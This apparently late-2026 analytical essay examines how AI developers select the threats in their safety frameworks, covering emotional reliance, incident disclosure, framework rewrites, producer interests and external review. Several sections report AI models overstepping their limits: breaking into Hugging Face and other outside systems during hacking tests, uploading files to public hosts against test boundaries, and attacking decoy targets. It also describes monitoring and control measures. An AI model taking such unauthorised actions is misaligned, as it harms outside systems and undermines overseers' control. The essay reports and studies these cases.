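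Anthropic compares each scenario with history when it selects threats, so observed harm can affect its choices. For example, a series of successful weapons projects could lead it to rank that threat higher. OpenAI uses five tests to judge what a capability could lead to. Under these tests, evidence that a harm is already happening matters only if it makes the causal path more plausible, and it doesn't give the threat priority over one that nobody has yet carried out.

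### Emotional reliance

An observed harm can become part of standard safety testing without being added to the core list, as OpenAI's treatment of emotional reliance shows. Emotional reliance is an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, for instance when a user withdraws from friends and family in favour of it. In April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it promised to keep studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for new models. It already tested how models respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

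By then, ChatGPT had been available for almost three years. By contrast, OpenAI published thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks in December 2023, well before its models approached them. Engineers can anticipate an attack on a power grid, and governments have worried about such attacks for decades. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but it had no comparable category for harm to a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day.

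Emotional reliance is still neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI now tests for it before releases, so a lack of tests can't be the whole explanation, though the tests may not predict harm accurately enough to meet its measurability criterion. Severity is the more likely obstacle, but whether emotional reliance is severe enough depends on how one counts the harm. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributed each year to one death or grave injury for every 100,000 of them, the total would be 5,000 a year, which is within OpenAI's "thousands". No one knows the real rate, and to estimate it, researchers would have to separate the chatbot's influence from the illness or loneliness that led many people to use it heavily.

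The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable would probably exclude emotional reliance anyway. A death is irreversible for the person and the family, but the company can prevent more deaths by retraining a model after the first bad cases, directing users to professional help or restricting what teenagers can do. On 30 October 2026 it announced new protections for teenagers and a report on community safety.

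Standard tests benefit users because staff can see before a release whether a new model handles these conversations worse than the last one. But the tests have no published threshold, so the company relies on its ordinary product judgement to decide whether to hold back a model that encourages emotional dependence.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system. An article republished in the Office of Rep. Lieu's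 *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes that case to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company.

Listing cyberattacks as a threat was not enough to prevent incidents. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023 and still had incidents, as did Anthropic, which had left cyberattacks out of its February 2026 Risk Report.

OpenAI's case suggests why. The accident happened during a cybersecurity test of the model, which a company runs when it takes a threat seriously. A developer that ran no such tests would have had fewer opportunities for this kind of accident, but it would also have known much less about its models.

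Another problem was that OpenAI had listed the right capability but guarded mainly against its misuse in released products. When OpenAI tested the protections on those products again after the incident, it concluded that they would have stopped the break-in. The framework, however, requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. That makes sense if the main danger is a criminal who gets access to the finished product, but less so if the model itself does something unauthorised while staff are still testing it.

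The third problem was that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it, according to Constantin, who cites the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI reserved its closest monitoring for what it considered the riskiest work. Any system that matches precautions to measured capability will apply too few precautions to a model that its developer underrates.

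None of this proves that tracking cybersecurity was useless, since there are only two companies to compare and neither has said how many tests it ran without trouble. The listing also had a clear effect a few weeks later, when OpenAI's tests suggested that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI already had a written rule for that situation, and it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

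The effect of the observed break-in is hard to separate from that of Astra's test results. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the incident the company stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let a model execute code or use tools with internet access. At least that step was a direct reaction to the break-in, though the longer pause probably had both causes.

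OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also promised to give recommended security controls to the outside companies that carry out its riskier tests, and Meta's case suggests that those companies need them.

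Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI also built a test based on it. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the model had been running and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce a specific behaviour. But a test modelled on one accident mainly checks for a repeat of that accident, so Astra's score is weaker evidence of what it might do in situations where nothing has gone wrong yet.

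Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after the British institute's tests, according to its August Risk Report. Both companies therefore treated the break-ins as evidence about threats already on their lists. That is reasonable, because a model that attacks outsiders without permission fits under either cybersecurity or misalignment. It also means the year's most dramatic incidents tested the companies' safeguards and estimates more than the completeness of their lists.

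### Which incidents the public learns about

An incident can influence an outside panel or a rival's framework only if the company involved discloses it. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI faced criticism for disclosing incidents slowly, and that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also reported incidents months late.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure policy and described six incidents it had not reported before. In one, from October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public information. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that. In another, from April 2026, AI agents had instructions to work only with local files. When they had trouble sharing them, one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others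 a link.

Both cases did far less damage than the Hugging Face break-in, but they would have been useful warnings that models would act outside a test's boundaries. Outsiders learned of the first case eleven months later, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's own staff drew the right lesson from it at the time.

Under OpenAI's new policy, researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, it chooses which of its own accidents to disclose, as it does with the cases in its misuse reports.

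### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI said that the break-in and the evidence about Astra had made the work more urgent.

The announcement is mainly about safeguards. OpenAI wants the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. That would address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since the existing rules concentrate on release. OpenAI did not say whether it would change the five tests or the three Tracked Categories, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it will set a threshold for fraud, persuasion or emotional reliance.

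OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's protections for research, internal use and public release, and its approach to incidents, but is not a new framework.

An essay published on 30 November, credited to OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, made a further proposal. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay calls for capability thresholds shared across the industry, which a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. To pass the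 first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

Unlike a list of dangers, such a threshold would require a developer to stop and check its safeguards whenever a model became much more capable in general, even if nobody had identified a particular threat. This might have helped with the model that OpenAI underestimated, if its perplexity had fallen (a sign of better prediction) as its hacking skills grew. But a developer couldn't use a general measure to work out which harms to look for once it had stopped. The threshold would also do little about emotional reliance, which depends on how a chatbot interacts with its users and can be a problem even in a model far from the frontier.

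## How much of the narrowing comes from producers' interests?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's core lists omit fraud and emotional reliance. Commercial interest is an obvious possible reason, since a threshold for either could one day delay a product. But a company might also omit a threat because it has no good test for it, has chosen to concentrate on the worst harms, or has no staff who know the subject.

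The focus on the worst harms probably explains most of the gaps in the core lists, judging by the published evidence. Producers' interests are easier to see in other decisions, such as which results a company stops publishing and when it drops a threshold. No study has properly separated the causes, and most of the records needed to do so are inside the companies.

### What each explanation predicts

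If commercial interest determines which threats are included, we should expect a developer to leave out threats that could delay its products or embarrass it, while producers with nothing to sell include them. We should also expect the developer's list to change when its incentives change. Institutional interest works in a similar way. For example, a government institute might avoid a subject that could jeopardise its access to unreleased models.

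If producers choose threats because they are easy to measure, outsiders who lack a test should leave out the same threats as developers, and both should add a threat to their lists soon after somebody builds a good test for it.

A company that deliberately focused on the worst harms would probably list sudden catastrophes, including some that are hard to measure or awkward for the company. It would leave out fraud and bias, however common they were. It would probably also search hard for catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet.

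The last explanation is shared background. Many people who write assessments trained in the same few fields and know each other. If this causes the narrowing, university and nonprofit authors from the same circle should miss the same threats that developers miss, while a bank regulator or a social worker might notice them easily.

The table applies these predictions, which are rough judgements, to four threats.

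| Threat | Interest | Measurement | Worst harms | Shared background | Developers' core lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Bias | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Sabotage by the developer's own models | Out | Out | In | In | In at Anthropic, under research at OpenAI |
| Automated AI research | Out | In | In | In | In at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

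All four explanations fit the absence of fraud, so it doesn't favour any of them. If interest alone explained the narrowing, developers would leave out automated AI research, but they include it. Measurement alone doesn't explain it either, because it predicts that they would include bias, which they leave out. A focus on the worst harms and a shared background both fit nearly everything in the table, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

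### The missing search for unknown dangers

One such piece of evidence is how hard developers look for new threats. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. A framework got 0% if it did not mention a practice, 25% if it addressed the practice partially with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, and two of them checked all the scores for consistency.

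Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for risk identification, which covers how a company finds and describes threats, was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest at 32%. Most companies monitored two to four risk areas. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they had left out other areas. Nine companies scored 0% on commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

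A company that wanted above all to prevent the worst harms would presumably want to discover them, so the low scores are evidence that a deliberate focus on those harms doesn't fully explain the narrowing. Difficulty doesn't fully excuse the low scores either, since Stelling and colleagues point to published methods for open-ended searching, including one that Anthropic described in 2022. Self-interest would explain the gap, because a newly discovered danger can only add to a developer's costs, and a developer that promises in writing to search could break that promise. Imitation would also explain it, because the companies borrowed from each other's frameworks.

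The study cannot choose between these explanations, because all twelve producers are companies and there is no comparison group without a product. (Readers should know that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework, which came third.)

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, have no doubt that producers' interests explain much of the narrowing. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. They argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would frighten investors and make policymakers ask whether the leading companies should exist, so developers have a strong reason to avoid making one, and to do so in ways they can plausibly deny. Their example is an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive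 models but did not cover it because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an estimate that the risk was small, but they do not accept ignorance as a reason to omit it.

This establishes a motive but not that the motive decided anything. A company would also write "We don't understand it yet" if measurement were the real obstacle. The essay is also evidence about shared background. Its authors worry about the same extreme outcomes as many developers' safety staff, and they still noticed that threats were missing. But the omissions they noticed were other extreme dangers, such as super-persuasion and risks nobody has foreseen, and they do not object to the omission of fraud.

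### Companies and universities study similar things

Universities have no model to sell, so their research offers a rough comparison with that of AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words that signal high-risk uses, such as "misinformation", "persuasive" and "clinician", and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

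Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with these high-risk areas. If commercial interest were the main reason for this neglect, the university share should have been much higher.

The figures for individual topics fit producers' interests more closely. After the adjustment for authorship, about 5 per 1,000 corporate papers concerned misinformation, compared with 15 per 1,000 academic ones. Hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies were the subject of about 16 per 1,000 corporate papers and 8 per 1,000 academic ones. Customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts, but the people harmed by misinformation are often not customers. However, the two groups had almost the same share of papers on persuasion, flattery and addictive design, roughly 4 per 1,000. None of the papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

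A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and a company may test for dangers it never writes about. The comparison may also understate the effect of producers' interests, since the universities' neglect could be partly due to companies' reluctance to share records of real conversations.

Strauss and colleagues blame the narrowing on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a concern with existential risk that puts improbable catastrophes ahead of present harms. In their account, this outlook spread through the companies and then into universities. If they are right, two of the explanations are connected, because people of similar background chose together to focus on the worst harms.

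Other research supports the idea of a close community with its own habits. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes an AI safety field that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and is at risk of intellectual monoculture. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 papers on AI safety with 4,226 on AI ethics. Three subjects accounted for 72% of the safety papers: the inner workings of models, attacks that reveal their weaknesses, and training them to behave as intended. Only about 1% of the safety papers studied people, and almost 94% relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Researchers with those habits would find it much more natural to build a test of a model's biology knowledge than to run a year-long study of lonely users.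 The effects of background and ease of measurement are hard to separate here, because training partly determines what a person finds easy to measure.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that AI researchers may be inclined to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms, because they tend to be wealthier than most people and to benefit from new technology.

Taking developers off a panel does not remove this shared background. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom reported working for a frontier AI company. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa. Such a panel is a good check on commercial interest but a weaker check on assumptions that Western AI specialists share.

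### Developers don't simply list what is easy to test

If lists of dangerous capabilities followed the available tests, they should resemble the public question sets that companies use to compare their models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six such sets, chosen partly because leading developers use most of them and partly because the questions might reveal something about safety. A language model sorted every question under the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies in the European code of practice. In an earlier check on a sample of 597 questions, its judgements agreed substantially with those of human experts.

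The questions mostly concerned tendencies. On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, though this includes ordinary factual questions on which any wrong answer counted. The number of questions on each of the following was much more uneven:

- discriminatory bias: 56,249
- manipulation, persuasion and deception: 642
- offensive cyber capabilities: 31
- CBRN: 17
- evading human oversight: 0
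- self-replication or self-improvement: 0
- automated AI research: 0

Prandi and colleagues treat the zeros as an alarming blind spot. This is a fair description of public benchmarks, but not of all testing. The six benchmarks are mainly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the study left out the separate tests that developers and government institutes have for biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

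A company's priorities more often determine the supply of tests than the other way round. Public benchmarks bear little resemblance to the developers' lists. Developers give their highest priority to subjects with almost no public questions and leave out bias, which has tens of thousands. They evidently decided that biological weapons and automated research mattered and then paid for tests. The omission of bias is weaker evidence, because questions about stereotypes do not measure harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so even a large supply of them would not satisfy OpenAI's measurability test.

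### Awkward threats that developers count

Anthropic has drawn attention to the chance that its own product might sabotage it, which a company that simply hid inconvenient dangers would not do. In October 2025, before its policy required any such document, it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

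Developers want AI to speed up their own work, so a threshold for automated AI research could interrupt their most valuable project. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one, according to a comparison of frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Google DeepMind also has exploratory levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to get around human control. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Self-interest might explain Meta's shorter list, but it cannot easily explain why the other three went further, since all four companies sell or use advanced AI.

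A company's interests have more room to influence how it rates a threat than whether it lists it, because a listed threat can still be rated as low. The people who judged the sabotage risk "very low" worked for the company that had already released the models. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work. A company can therefore list a threat and still define it too narrowly. This may be an honest mistake, and Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment that August when the evidence became more worrying. Companies are therefore not simply hiding awkward threats, but their interests may still subtly influence how they define and rate the threats they include.

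### Do developers exaggerate the extreme risks?

Some critics think that developers' interests instead lead them to overstate catastrophe. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* (2025) reported. Regulatory capture is when an industry or company gets the government to write rules in its favour. On this theory, frightening warnings lead to safety laws, the laws impose costs that a rich company can afford, and smaller rivals fall behind.

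Wilcox (2026), in the partisan opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Anthropic sells access to closed models, while some of its competitors publish their models' weights for anyone to run. Suspicion of open models would help Anthropic whether or not it was justified.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The dispute seems to have started with California's SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly. The law doesn't fit the regulatory capture theory well, because its duty to publish a framework applies to large developers, including Anthropic, and not to startups. In August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that many people outside Silicon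 Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Sacks answered that rules often exist because wealthy industry groups persuaded governments to adopt them (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026)). Both statements are true of some regulation, but they don't show what Anthropic was trying to do.

The company's requests to lawmakers are a better guide. In 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model that lacked sufficient safeguards. That could hurt Anthropic. But the draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and Zvi objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard was too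 weak to justify this. Cimino said the company would revise that part. Because the draft would have both created a new risk for Anthropic and relieved it of some state rules, it looks like ordinary lobbying, which mixes conviction with self-interest.

The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies that issue them. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Sacks said Amodei should explain how the company could make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead it. The harm may have been bearable, since Wilcox values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion at the share offering.

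The theory that companies' interests shape their threat lists cannot be tested if a missing threat shows that a company is hiding its dangers and a listed one shows that it is advertising them. No list could then count against it. To be testable, the theory has to predict which extreme threats a company will stress, presumably those whose remedies burden rivals most. Biological weapons fit this prediction, because one remedy is to monitor users for dangerous requests, which rivals that publish their model weights cannot do. Sabotage by AI models fits badly, because guarding against it means monitoring the models a company uses for its own work, and that burden falls most on the companies that use AI most heavily internally.

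### From correlation to cause

Even a clear link between producers' interests and the capabilities they cover would not show which influenced the other. Research on social media has the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in papers about users sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about how the platforms work. The researchers found no such imbalance in three other areas, including mental health.

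Companies might have drawn scientists towards convenient subjects, or they might have supported scientists who already preferred those subjects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, an AI developer's list of dangerous capabilities would look the same whether the company encouraged its staff to worry about pathogens instead of fraud or people who already worried about pathogens chose to work there.

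The comparisons that come closest to testing the effect of producers' interests follow one company over time, or set companies beside nonprofits that build the same kind of product. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Scores ran from 0, for no information on the subject, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

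Outside evaluations scored more than three times as high as developers' own. The gap proves little, because the researchers found the outside papers by searching for the seven subjects, and a paper about bias will naturally discuss bias in detail. Changes within companies are better evidence. Meta reported in some depth on bias and harm for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Across all developers, the average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Difficulty can't explain that decline, because companies that had once reported the figures knew how to do so.

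Ten interviews with people at commercial and nonprofit developers suggest why. One interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Hardly any other evidence on this subject includes such direct statements of motive, but these come from a few anonymous people.

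Nonprofit developers and companies both averaged 0.56 overall, but nonprofits, like universities, reported more on environmental impact. If interests affect reporting, a difference should appear there, because the figures are easy to produce but embarrassing to publish. However, nonprofits also tend to train smaller models, so they may have had less to be embarrassed about. Reuel and colleagues show that interests affect what developers report about social harms. This makes it more likely that interests also affect developers' lists of severe threats, but it doesn't demonstrate it, because none of the seven subjects is a catastrophic capability.

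The timing of changes to xAI's safety framework is similarly suggestive. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The threat was severe and measurable, so neither a focus on the worst harms nor a lack of tests explains the change. But xAI may have concluded that it had set the thresholds too low. It is also suggestive that OpenAI started covering manipulation risks again once European rules required it.

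### Records that would settle the matter

To find out why a threat is missing, an investigator would need to know whether anyone proposed it and what happened next. If no one at the company ever mentioned the invented bank run, for example, the likely cause is the staff's background. If a committee rejected it as too small, the cause is the focus on the worst harms. A note that nobody could design a test for it would point to the difficulty of measurement. If it appeared in a draft and disappeared after the sales team saw what a threshold might delay, that would be strong evidence that the company's interests played a part.

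The most useful record would therefore be a dated list of every threat that staff or outsiders proposed, with the reason for each rejection. Drafts would show what changed and when, minutes would show who objected, and budgets would show which tests the company had refused to pay for.

People seldom write down an embarrassing motive, so the minutes of a single meeting might mislead. A pattern across many rejected threats would be harder to hide. Outside experts could rate each proposed threat for severity and ease of testing without knowing which ones the company had accepted. Other people could estimate how much a threshold for each threat would cost the company. If the company rejected threats with costly thresholds more often than equally severe and equally testable threats with cheaper ones, its own interests would be the best explanation for the difference.

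A few public documents show part of such a trail. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it published both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic also removed a promise to pause development unilaterally from its policy that month and explained why at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. But these documents all concern threats that had already appeared in published documents, and no developer has released a list of the threats it rejected.

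## Does independent review widen the list of threats?

An outside reviewer with enough access could ask a developer which threats it rejected and why. So far, developers have mostly given reviewers other tasks. Reviewers have found weak arguments and understated risks in Anthropic's assessments, but their published work has focused on threats the company had already chosen to examine. Outsiders studied both Anthropic and OpenAI during the months of 2026 when neither company added a threat to its core list.

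### Three questions for a reviewer

A company can ask a reviewer whether its tests were sound, whether it followed its own rules, or whether it chose the right threats. Only the last question is directly about coverage.

Suppose a developer has never thought of the invented gang that uses cloned voices to start a bank run. A reviewer of its tests would examine how staff measured the model's skill at biology and hacking, and might find no fault. A reviewer of its compliance would confirm that the company had assessed every threat its policy names and published the results on time. The developer could do perfectly in both reviews and still not know about the bank-run threat. Someone would have to compare the policy's list of threats with the dangers that exist outside the company to notice that it was missing.

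Reviews of tests and compliance can still widen a list indirectly. A tester may see a model do something alarming that nobody was looking for. A compliance reviewer can insist that a company add a missing threat if the rules name it. For example, if a company had signed the European code but not assessed manipulation, an auditor could ask for that assessment. But when the reviewer is checking compliance with a company's own policy, the company has chosen which threats the policy names.

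The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents third-party assessment largely as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, with outsiders adding independent methods and expertise. A reviewer who does this starts from the company's claims, which don't cover threats the company has overlooked. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, goes further, arguing that outsiders cover more because no company's staff have every relevant perspective and skill. The paper attributes this benefit to independent evaluators, not to those under contract to the developer, so the benefit may shrink when the developer sets the task.

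### Anthropic's rules for external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires external review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are met: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second condition is met. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report when these conditions aren't met.

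The conditions make sense if the reviewer's job is to read evidence that the public cannot see. They have little to do with which threats the report covers, because a report can leave out a threat even if nothing in it is redacted.

People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In November, METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this looked like enough to cross the threshold, as Zvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stood, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown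 Calls* (2026). The policy relies on Anthropic's conclusion rather than Cotra's, so the company decides when it needs a reviewer unless the Trust steps in.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must also have no relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A team that earned four-fifths of its income from AI developers would not fit that description, though the Trust could still reject it.

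The rule on expertise may affect coverage more than the rules on conflicts of interest do. Reviewers must have significant experience of evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and must understand how such evaluations can mislead. These are the right qualifications for checking tests, but they would exclude a bank regulator or fraud investigator who had never evaluated a model, and such people are the most likely to notice that bank runs are missing from the list of threats.

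The policy gives reviewers four topics:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks";
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are;
- whether they disagree with any of its key claims, and why;
- how Anthropic could further reduce the risks it has identified.

Reviewers also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement.

None of the review topics expressly includes whether Anthropic has identified the right risks. The policy does require each report to state the criteria for choosing threats, so a reviewer judging the reasoning could test the list against them. A reviewer could also treat a threat's low priority as a key claim and dispute it. Reviewers may publish any concern about the report as long as they don't disclose confidential information. They may therefore complain that a threat is missing, but they have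 no duty to look for missing threats.

Anthropic can also divide a report among reviewers by subject, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. A biologist would then read about pathogens and an alignment researcher about sabotage, and perhaps nobody would consider the whole list of threats.

Timing also limits what a review can change. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. A complaint about a missing threat would probably come too late to change that report and could affect only the next one, three to six months later. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust conduct theirs.

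Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could object if a Risk Report had no selection criteria, but not if the criteria were poor.

### What the published reviews examined

In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, adding to its reviews of the company's pilot sabotage report and the February section on automated research. Each of the three reviews concerned a danger that Anthropic had already chosen to write about, and none was mainly about the company's choice of threats.

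METR did see some material beyond the published arguments. For the review of the pilot report, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees, according to METR (2025). That access helps a reviewer judge whether the company has good reasons for thinking sabotage unlikely. A reviewer could also use such interviews to ask which other threats staff had considered listing.

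SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of the February report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Its specialists can tell Anthropic whether it has missed a route to a pathogen. That could be valuable, but it would add a threat model within a category already on the list. They would not be expected to propose new categories outside their field, such as bank runs.

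METR's largest correction so far concerns the seriousness of a threat that was already listed, so it leaves the list unchanged. For its November assessment, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, interviewed employees, and read public and private versions of the August Risk Report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. A reader trying to judge the danger from Anthropic's models may learn more from that correction than from an extra threat listed in the next report.

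### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said these evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits developers to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

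*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced Anthropic's first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

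METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Many of their terms appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in the documents Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

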